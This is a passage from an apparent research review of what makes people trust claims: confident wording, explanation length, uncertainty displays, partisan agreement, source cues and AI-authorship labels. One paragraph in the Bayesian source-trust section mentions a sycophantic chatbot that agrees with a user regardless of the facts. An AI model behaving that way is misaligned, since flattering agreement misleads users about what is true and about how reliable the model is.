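Surer wording strongly increased users' confidence with all three models. Users were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers that gave no reasons. The data comparing long and short explanations were 25 times more likely if length affected confidence than if it did not. But long explanations did not make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. The longer text raised confidence in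 right and wrong answers alike, which is a change in response bias.

The evidence for tone is stronger than the evidence for length, because Warren and colleagues also found that stated confidence had an effect in a different population. The length finding comes from one study, though it held across three models and two kinds of question.

### Evidence against a simple rule

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) provide some evidence that the surest and smoothest text is not always the most believable. They passed texts through chains of 100 AI agents, all running the same model, and told each agent to share the important parts with the next. One set of ten texts described the link between artificial sweeteners and weight, in language that ranged from very hesitant to absurdly sure ("biological certainty"). The originals scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness.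 After 100 steps, all ten were near 4.4.

About 200 people then read a hesitant text and an assertive one, either as first written or as they came out of the chain. The chain raised the credibility of the hesitant text from 3.78 to 4.42 on a seven-point scale, and that of the assertive text from 3.42 to 4.31, while making the assertive text less assertive. Readers also found the level of confidence in both texts more appropriate after the chain. Moderate certainty may therefore convince people more than either extreme, although the originals were extreme on purpose and the chain changed more than their tone. Higher credibility did not make people more willing to use sweeteners.

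In a separate test, the chain cut a news article about library renovations from 195 words to about 50 and kept about 9 of its 26 details. Most hedged statements and quotations disappeared within the first few steps. People who read the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, against 81% for readers of the original, largely because some of the answers were no longer in the text. They also noticed that something was missing, and rated the shortened article 2.86 for sufficiency of information on a seven-point scale, against 3.49 for the original. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured credibility with the sweetener texts and recall with the news article. They conclude that AI transmission makes text more credible while removing information, but their tests leave open whether one text can lose its facts and gain credibility at the same time.

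*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against an effect of length or readability. In the study, 407 people read a recommendation by experts on how much money an invented city should set aside for the risks of a flood barrier, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant always used the same counterarguments, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments through their job or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

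| Assistant | Words per answer | Reading ease | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 97.5 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| Neutral, tailored to the user | 118.5 | 39.6 | 4.4 |
| Warm, not tailored | 97.6 | 33.9 | 4.0 |
| Warm, tailored to the user | 118.8 | 44.3 | 8.2 |

Yazan and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words. The assistant that was hardest to read persuaded people most. When they added length and readability to their statistical model, neither significantly predicted persuasion (p = 0.38 for length and 0.22 for readability when they added each separately). If anything, the estimates suggested that longer answers and easier answers were less persuasive. Among people who had the same kind of assistant, neither length nor readability correlated significantly with persuasion.

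These results count against the idea that easier or longer text always persuades more, but they do not contradict Steyvers and colleagues. The average length differed by only 21 words between conditions, whereas Steyvers and colleagues compared answers of about 9 words with answers of up to about 115. The outcomes also differ, because the flood-barrier arguments were opinions about an imaginary project and participants had no fact to get right or wrong.

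### Why length, content and readability are hard to separate

A writer can rarely change the fluency, length or confidence of an answer without changing the other two. In the flood-barrier experiment, tailored answers were longer because they included analogies from the user's work or hobbies, and they were also easier to read. Controlling for length means comparing tailored and untailored answers of the same length, and there were few of those. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of length and readability from those of tailoring and warmth.

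The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues has a similar problem. Going from 9 words to about 30 adds a reason where there was none, and readers can justifiably give a reason some weight. People who do not know an answer often cannot explain it, so among human speakers an explanation is some evidence of knowledge. Comparing short explanations with long ones comes closer to testing length alone, but the long ones may still contain extra arguments or more checkable claims, which could themselves persuade people.

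Asking a model to change its tone can also change the content of its explanation. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they have the same velocity just afterwards. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 explain why it was unsure of this answer, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible when they are stuck together. In one short version, it also named a different option as correct. Such an explanation gives readers a reason to doubt the answer besides its hesitant tone. Steyvers and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure. This kept more of the content fixed and gave similar results, so tone probably has an effect of its own.

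A cleaner test of length would fix the claims and reasons in advance and vary only the number of words used to express them. A test of readability would need versions of equal length, some in plain words and some in difficult ones. Half of the answers should be wrong, so that researchers can see whether a change in wording affects how well people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more trusting.

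### Displays of uncertainty and evidence

If users respond to tone, developers could make it reflect the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of a simple rule that uses the hesitant wording when the model's confidence is below one cut-off, the sure wording when it is above a second, higher cut-off, and the middle wording in between. For GPT-3.5 the cut-offs were 65% and 75%. They reused data from the second experiment, keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to follow the rule, and did not test it on new participants.

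| Model | Users' calibration error, ordinary wording | Users' calibration error, matched wording | Users' AUC, ordinary wording | Users' AUC, matched wording | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC between users and models. For GPT-3.5, this corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to 0.7. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But the average AUC for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs they tried is 0.649, which is still higher than with ordinary wording.

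Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Someone at home could look up the answer, so the benefit in ordinary use may depend on whether hesitant wording makes people check. The method also cannot flag errors the model makes with high confidence.

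Warren and colleagues tested displays placed beside or below the answer. Some participants saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a speech bubble with the same information. Others saw source icons, alone or with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Participants rated answers with high-confidence cues as more accurate (3.77) than answers with low-confidence cues (3.62). The researchers assigned these cues regardless of whether the answer was correct, and the cues had about the same effect on ratings of correct and incorrect answers.

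If these effects simply add up, a cue that was always right would roughly double the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect answers, from 0.15 to 0.30 points on the five-point scale, and a cue that was always wrong would close it. No format differed significantly from any other in its effect on rated accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Answers with source icons alone had the highest average rating, at 3.794, but the icons appeared beside right and wrong answers alike. Icons can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they open the sources, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which users often did not.

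People also disagree about what a confidence display means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Such a user would check less than someone who reads "85%" as a 15% chance of error.

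Uncertainty displays can also make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's answers. Users relied less on wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding a panel that showed how many of a summary's claims had support (such as "5/5") and named some sources. With this panel, participants rated true summaries at 8.08 and false ones at 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points on the ten-point scale. A plain "Made with AI" label produced a gap of 1.66. But the researchers set the panel by hand to always be right, which comes close to telling participants the answer. The result shows that people will follow such a panel and sets an upper limit on how much a real one could help.

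A working panel would need to calculate its score automatically. Zhang and colleagues propose a formula that, with their settings, is

$$D = (1-P)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{s} w(s,c)\Bigr)^{1.2}\right)$$

A program splits the text into claims $c$ and runs a web search for each. Every supporting website $s$ adds a weight $w$, which is larger if the site is reputable and its text closely matches the claim. Tanh keeps the total below 1. The program also has the model answer the same question five times. $P$ is the share of answer pairs that contradict each other, so answers that keep changing get a low score.

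The researchers tested the formula on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. Its AUC was 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), hardly better than chance. The web evidence alone scored 0.470 and the consistency check alone 0.601. Many websites repeat popular misconceptions, and a model that shares a misconception may repeat it all five times. Participants tended to follow the panel when it was right, so a false answer with a high score would probably be more convincing than the same answer with no score.

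## Claims that fit a person's beliefs and group identity

A claim can agree with what someone already believes, or it can flatter or protect a group they belong to. In politics the two usually coincide, so people often treat them as the same, but either can happen without the other. A Democrat who expects her party to lose an election will be pleased but surprised by a poll that puts it ahead. Someone who has always thought that cold weather causes colds will readily accept an article that says so, though no group has a stake in the matter.

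A claim that fits a person's beliefs has a high prior, because they already have reasons, good or bad, to think it likely. It is also easier to process, because it matches what comes to mind. If a claim favours a person's group, they could feel it is true because they want it to be, and so look less hard for flaws in it. But people also learn from their groups. If a voter thinks her party usually backs good policies, its support for a bill gives her some evidence that the bill is good, whether or not she enjoys agreeing with the party.

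### The case for motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to be right, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Researchers usually speak of motivated reasoning when directional goals dominate.

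The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that group loyalty creates strong directional goals. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does them no harm. But they could lose trust, standing and even work if they disagree with their friends and colleagues. They therefore have an incentive to interpret the evidence as their group does, which Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. He expects this only for the few facts that have become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. By the same logic, the effect should be weaker when a mistake would hurt the person who makes it, as with a question about their own symptoms.

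In 2018, Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed a broader identity-based model in which people weigh accuracy against goals such as belonging and status. As Sultan, Tump and colleagues summarize it in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), people's need to see their own party more favorably than the other makes news that flatters it more believable.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people evaluate information that differs only in whether it suits their politics. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about invented studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups thought the research was better when the results supported their view, even though the methods were the same. In 2003 Geoffrey Cohen found that Democrats and Republicans both thought more highly of a welfare policy when he told them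 their own party in Congress supported it.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) combined 51 such experiments, with over 18,000 American participants, in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, or a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information. It was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Critics objected that the choice of studies favoured finding the two sides similarly biased, and Ditto, Clark and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. A more basic dispute is whether these experiments measure motivation at all.

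### How agreement can raise trust without a wish to be flattered

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that these experiments often cannot separate political motivation from an effort to be accurate. Reversing a study's result changes how much readers like it, but also how well it fits what they believe. Changing which party supports a policy also changes what readers can infer about the policy. A reader who only wants to be right could judge the study or policy differently for these reasons alone.

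The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied this idea to news in 2006. Readers often cannot check a report, so they judge the outlet partly by whether its reports fit what they already think. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this slant can arise even when readers don't want confirmation and reporters have no agenda.

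Suppose that a reader gives a claim X a probability of 0.8 and knows nothing about a source that comments on it. The source is equally likely to be good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or random, in which case it is right half the time. A good source will say X if X is true and it is right, or if X is false and it is wrong:

$$P(\text{says X}\mid\text{good}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

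A random source says X with probability 0.5. If the source does say X, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{says X}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.60$$

If the source says that X is false, the 0.74 becomes 0.26 and the probability that the source is good falls to about 0.34. The reader trusts the source more when it agrees with them because they think a good source probably would agree, not because they want to be flattered.

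Readers with different priors draw different conclusions when the same source says X:

| Prior for X | Belief in X afterwards | Probability that the source is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Trust can build quickly. If the source agrees with the reader on five unrelated claims, each of which the reader thinks 80% likely, the reader's estimate of the probability that the source is good rises to 0.88. This is reasonable if about 80% of such beliefs are true. If the reader is badly mistaken, the same calculation leads them to trust poor sources and distrust good ones. The calculation also assumes that the source reaches its view independently. A sycophantic chatbot that has seen the user's opinion may agree whatever the facts are, in which case its agreement is not evidence that it is reliable.

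A reader who finds a study's result surprising can reasonably suspect a flaw that the description leaves out, and this explains part of the capital punishment result. Ditto and colleagues accept that such explanations are hard to rule out. They tried to limit the problem by excluding studies that measured only people's general attitudes, such as whether they support the death penalty. Druckman and McGrath (2019) conclude in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that the evidence on climate change fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible.

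### Experiments that separate the two explanations

The table suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. A reader who thinks X is exactly as likely to be true as false learns nothing about a source from whether it says X. If such a reader still trusts the source more when its message is welcome, the extra trust must have another cause.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used this in an experiment with about 1,000 Americans. They answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change, each time giving a number that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their number. It came from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and they had to estimate the chance that it was the truthful one. Thaler's model of their answer is

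$$\operatorname{logit} P(T\mid x) = \operatorname{logit} p + \log\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(x\mid F)} + \varphi\,[m(T,x)-m(F,x)]$$

$T$ and $F$ stand for the truthful and the false source, $x$ is the message, $p$ is the chance of a truthful source before the message arrives, and logit is the log odds. The function $m$ measures how attractive each possibility is, and $\varphi$ measures how much that attraction affects the person's judgment. The middle term is zero because each person has called "above" and "below" equally likely. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, $\varphi$ is also zero, so the message should make no difference.

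Participants thought messages that fit their party's views were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against those views. The effect was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. Ratings for messages on neutral topics fell in between.

This is good evidence for a directional motive, but the motive is weak. If ratings centre on 50%, a welcome message had the same effect as evidence 1.2 times as likely to come from the truthful source as from the false one. This interpretation assumes that people gave their true midpoints. If someone stated a slightly more moderate number and believed there was a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on their party's side of it, Bayes' theorem alone would produce the same 9-point gap. Thaler checked for such misreporting and concluded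 that it probably didn't explain the result.

Celniker and Ditto measured beliefs and wishes separately in *Of preferences and priors* (2024). In four studies, 4,010 people judged the quality of political research either with or without knowing its results. They also reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, both answers helped explain the bias in people's ratings. They add that the two may not be fully separate, because people may believe a policy works partly because they want it to.

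In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) instead varied the order of information. They told participants which politicians supported or opposed real ballot proposals, either before or after giving them reasons for or against the proposals. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem should reach the same conclusion in either order. But if party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement should matter more when they learn of it first.

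Endorsements from a participant's own party had more than twice the effect of a reason in favour, but the order made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those assigned to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to support it than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue for a position therefore seems to change how people take in information.

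These results are compatible with Thaler's. The ballot proposals had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they probably didn't threaten anyone's identity, while Thaler chose topics on which the parties differ. Thaler's messages also gave people no information to judge them by, which makes the effect of a weak motive easier to see. The order test would also miss people who reinterpret arguments they remember after learning their party's position.

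### Whether skill with numbers makes people more partisan

If people reason like lawyers for their own side, those who reason best might be the most biased. Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults, who had to interpret a small table of results. For some the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives the numbers for one version of the gun problem:

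| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without (107 of 128), so the data support gun control. But most people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that gun control increases crime. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

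People who scored higher on a numeracy test did better on the skin-cream problem. On the gun problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted their side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the original evidence that skill increases bias was not strong.

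Later studies mostly failed to find this effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count six failures, three mixed results and one independent success, in Australia. The failures include *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues. Kahan and Ellen Peters replied in 2017 that critics had used small samples that did not represent the American public. A guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), also questioned whether one early failure was close enough to the original experiment to count.

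To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the same numbers in the table and added four political topics to gun control. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited people's politics. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and only 2 points among the rest. This was the reverse of the original pattern, though the contrast was not significant.

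The study did find a simpler bias. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. When the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy's effects, identity still made a difference of 8.1 points, and prior belief made a difference of 6.1 points. This suggests that both matter, although if prior belief was measured only roughly, some of its effect would be counted as an effect of identity.

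Research on news headlines has not settled whether analytical thinkers are more partisan. Sultan and colleagues found that people with higher scores on a test of analytical thinking leaned more towards news that suited their side, but the researchers advise caution because the effect is small. Hubeny and colleagues found no association between analytical thinking and this bias. In both studies, analytical thinkers were better at telling true news from false.

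### What political agreement does to judgments of news

A claim's fit with a person's beliefs could affect discernment, response bias or both. People might know more about subjects their own side cares about, and so judge news that favors their side more accurately. They might instead judge unfavorable news more accurately because they examine it more closely. Or they might call favorable news true more often, whether or not it is.

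Sultan and colleagues reanalysed 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 papers, 14 of which compared news that suited people's politics with news that did not. The two reviews use different scales, so their numbers cannot be compared directly.

| Effect of political agreement | Sultan and colleagues | Pfänder and Altay |
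|---|---|---|
| Size of change in discernment | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Size of change in response bias | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.37) | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.94) |

In both reviews, agreement clearly changed response bias, but any change in discernment was too small to distinguish from zero. Pfänder and Altay's measure of response bias adds the change in ratings of true news to the change in ratings of false news, so 0.78 means each moved by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. The overall gap between ratings of true and false news was larger, at 1.12. Agreement therefore shifts ratings considerably, but people still usually rate true news from the other side above false news from their own.

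Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news that goes against their politics, rather than too gullible about news that suits them. This is less certain than the finding that people treat the two kinds of news differently, because it depends on which headlines researchers choose. Most studies take false headlines from fact-checking sites, and these may be unusually easy to recognise as false. In three papers that collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, people erred towards believing too much.

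Neither review shows why agreement has this effect. It could come from a strong prior or from a wish to believe. Either would add the same amount to the log-odds of every claim that fits a person's beliefs, true or false, and so would change response bias but not discernment. Sultan and colleagues add a third possibility, that people have already seen the news they agree with. In the six studies that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to judge familiar headlines true, so repetition may explain some or all of the effect of agreement.

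Sultan and colleagues also found that Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true news from false. One explanation they offer is that misinformation more often favours conservative positions and true news more often favours liberal ones. If so, Republicans would accept more falsehoods even if both groups were equally inclined to believe news that favours their side.

### Moving in the same direction on the same evidence

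In a series of survey experiments, the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that people with opposing politics responded to the same information by changing their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. His book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) argues against the idea that people mainly defend their side, in which case unwelcome evidence should leave them unmoved or push them the other way. In 2018 Andrew Guess and Coppock reported experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. The capital punishment experiment was a new version of the 1979 study, and people did not become more extreme after reading evidence against their views.

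Group loyalty is much harder to change. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, confirmed that ordinary campaign messages do not change which party people identify with. Even when asked to imagine extraordinary events that favoured the other party, such as an economic collapse, only 12% of people thought they would switch. A person can therefore change their mind about a policy without becoming less loyal to their party.

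Parallel movement counts against strong forms of motivated reasoning, but a weak motive could make one side move less without reversing its direction. Parallel movement is also consistent with the finding that people rate unwelcome research as worse. In the earlier example, readers with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 both become more confident in X when the source says X, and under Bayes' theorem their odds on X rise by the same factor, 7/3. But the reader who already believed X now trusts the source more, while the one who doubted X trusts it less. The believer should expect a later, unrelated claim from the source to be right about 74% of the time, and the doubter about 64%.

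## Whether the source makes a difference

The evidence mostly supports the view that repetition adds to belief in a claim whatever its source. But the source also matters, and people who can see it when they judge a claim often give it more weight than repetition. People often say that a familiar or fluent claim feels true regardless of who makes it, and Ye and colleagues say much the same about repetition in the introduction to their meta-analysis. This is wrong if it means that the source has no influence.

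Some readers never notice who made a claim, some notice but later forget, and some remember and use that knowledge.

### When readers can see the source

In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of sources and repetition together in three experiments. They used the standard repetition experiment but showed a source next to most statements when participants rated their truth from 1 to 6. In Norway, 91 students saw statements with an expert source such as the University of Oslo, a layperson with an unrelated job, or no source. In Germany, two groups of 64 and 80 people saw headlines with the logo of a real or invented news outlet, and the group of 64 also saw headlines with no source.

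| Average truth rating | Norway | Germany, 64 people | Germany, 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible source | 4.55 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| No source | 4.17 | 3.49 | – |
| Layperson or invented outlet | 3.88 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Repeated statement | 4.28 | 3.73 | 3.91 |
| New statement | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.37 |

The source had a larger effect than repetition in the first two experiments and a smaller one in the third. The two effects were additive, so repetition helped claims from doubtful sources about as much as claims from credible ones. The samples were large enough to detect a moderate departure from this pattern, but could have missed a smaller one.

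In the third experiment, people rated repeated headlines from invented outlets as slightly truer than new headlines from real ones. They also distrusted headlines that contradicted something they had just read, for example by naming Italy instead of Turkey as the main producer of hazelnuts. This happened even when the later headline came from a real outlet, so a reliable source is at a disadvantage when it corrects an earlier claim.

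People did not always doubt claims from sources they distrusted. In the second experiment, they rated the invented outlets 3.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness and the real ones 7.0, but they rated the invented outlets' headlines about as true as headlines with no source. Nadarevic and colleagues did not check which statements were true, so their experiments cannot show whether paying attention to sources makes people more accurate.

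### When readers forget the source

In 1992 Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci studied what happens when people have to remember the source. They told participants that some speakers were truthful and others were not, and later asked them to rate the statements without naming the speakers. They concluded that familiarity raises belief automatically, whereas using the source requires a person to recollect it. In a simplified version of their model, the chances of accepting a repeated statement are

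$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{truthful speaker}) = r + (1-r)f, \qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{liar}) = (1-r)f$$

Here $r$ is the chance that a person recollects the speaker, and $f$ is the chance that they accept a familiar statement when they don't recollect the speaker. Suppose that $f$ is 0.6 and that people accept half of all new statements. If they recollect the speaker half the time, they accept 80% of the truthful speaker's statements and 30% of the liar's. If they recollect the speaker only 10% of the time, the figures are 64% and 54%, so they accept the liar's repeated statements more often than new ones.

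Nadarevic and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Sharmistha Law that fits this model. People read marketing claims from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, or an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later they rated the claims without seeing the source. Those who remembered the source were more likely to believe a claim if it came from the trustworthy one. When people had forgotten the source, they rated even claims from the untrustworthy one as truer than new claims.

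In *Source memory for advertisements*, people likewise rated product claims as much less credible when they were labeled "advertisement" than when they came from a trustworthy product test. This difference was much smaller when people were tested later.

But forgetting the source is probably not the main reason repetition raises belief. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that if it were, the effect of repetition should grow with time, as people forget where they read something. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect averaged 0.46 when people rated the statements immediately and 0.25 after more than a week. These averages come from different studies, but they give no sign that the effect grows.

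### Cues that a source is unreliable

Ye and colleagues also looked at experiments in which participants learned that a statement's source was unreliable when they first encountered the statement. For example, researchers might tell them that every statement in a female voice was false. The meta-analytic estimate for these cues is g = −0.73 (95% confidence interval −0.95 to −0.50, 16 effect sizes). The near-zero estimate for labels on individual statements is g = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.38, five effect sizes).

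These figures probably show how much each kind of cue changed the repetition effect, rather than the effect that remained. The figures for the different kinds of falsity cue average about −0.68 when weighted by the number of effect sizes. This is close to the reported difference between falsity cues and no cue (−0.66), and far from the reported average effect with falsity cues (−0.18). If so, labels left the usual effect of 0.43 almost unchanged, while source cues reversed it to about −0.30.

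Repetition may still have raised belief despite the reversal. Only the repeated statements came with a warning about their source, and the warning could have lowered belief by more than repetition raised it. This would fit the results of Nadarevic and colleagues, in which the effects of source and repetition were additive.

The comparison of cue types was exploratory, and the averages may be imprecise. If the effects of cues vary between settings as much as those of repetition do, an average of five results could be wrong by about 0.4 in either direction, even if every study were very large. With sixteen results, the possible error falls to about 0.2, but only if the results are independent, and several may come from the same study or use the same statements.

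Some cues are also more informative than others. Someone who knows that a speaker always lies can judge every statement by that speaker to be false. A note that fact-checkers dispute a claim is weaker evidence. Ye and colleagues cite one study in which such a note did little to reduce the repetition effect, but the explicit label "false" eliminated it. Real sources are rarely wrong every time, so distrust of a newspaper or a chatbot will probably have a smaller effect than these experiments suggest.

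### The sleeper effect

If people forget why they distrusted a message, it might become more persuasive over time. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported such a "sleeper effect" in 1949, after showing American soldiers an army propaganda film. On some questions, the film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues first suggested that the soldiers had forgotten the source, and later that the soldiers remembered it but no longer connected it with the message.

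Psychologists soon treated the effect as established, but *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973) found that it might appear only under restrictive conditions. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reported that no study since the original had found a statistically significant rise in agreement with a distrusted source. Researchers had instead found that the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed, which also happens if the trusted message loses influence and the distrusted message's influence stays the same.

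Gillig and Greenwald looked for a real rise in agreement over time in seven experiments with 656 people. Participants watched a message against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups, or in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. Some learned that the message came from a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine, and others that it was not necessarily factual. Ten to 14 days later, agreement with these messages had hardly changed, although the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale.

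Later researchers did find the effect under narrower conditions. In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues found it when the message was persuasive and the reason for distrust was strong enough to suppress the message's influence at first. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and others reported 17 experiments in which it appeared mostly when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available studies in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and reached similar conclusions. The sleeper effect therefore seems to be real but unusual, and most of the evidence concerns opinions rather than beliefs about facts.

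*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found that warnings reduced belief in false news headlines at first, but that belief had risen again two weeks later. It rose even when the warning came before the headline, which should prevent a sleeper effect. Readers who see a headline again without its warning may not remember that they once knew it was false.

### When readers do not know that AI wrote a text

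Readers who see no source may infer one from the writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. They also thought these writers were more educated.

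In another test, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive when the AI had changed how the writer came across more. The AI may also have added better reasons, so style alone may not explain these results. But readers were partly crediting writers with qualities that the model had supplied.

Specialists are not necessarily better at recognising AI writing. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge summaries of research papers. The participants could not reliably tell which summaries a language model had written or edited, but were confident in their guesses. Their guesses were related to how clear and credible they found the summaries. This does not show that suspecting AI lowered their ratings, since a reader who dislikes a summary may conclude that AI wrote it. The study used Llama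 3.1 8B, a small and now old model.

### When a label says that AI wrote a text

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label did not significantly change this rise or how accurate people thought the message was, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

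*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 0.21 and 0.12 points on a six-point scale. In the first experiment, the drop was similar for true and false headlines, and people also gave lower accuracy ratings to human-written headlines that were wrongly labelled as AI-generated. Labelling a headline as false had about three times as large an effect as labelling it as AI-generated.

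| | Gallegos and colleagues | Altay and Gilardi |
|---|---|---|
| What each person read | One argued message | 10 or 16 headlines |
| Description of the source | Expert AI model | Generated by artificial intelligence |
| Main outcome | Change in support for a policy | Perceived accuracy and willingness to share |
| Accuracy of the material | Factual errors corrected | True and false headlines |

These differences could explain the results. A reader can judge an argument by its reasons, but a headline offers few, so the source can have more influence. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. People may also notice a label more when they see several headlines and only some are labeled than when they read a single message.

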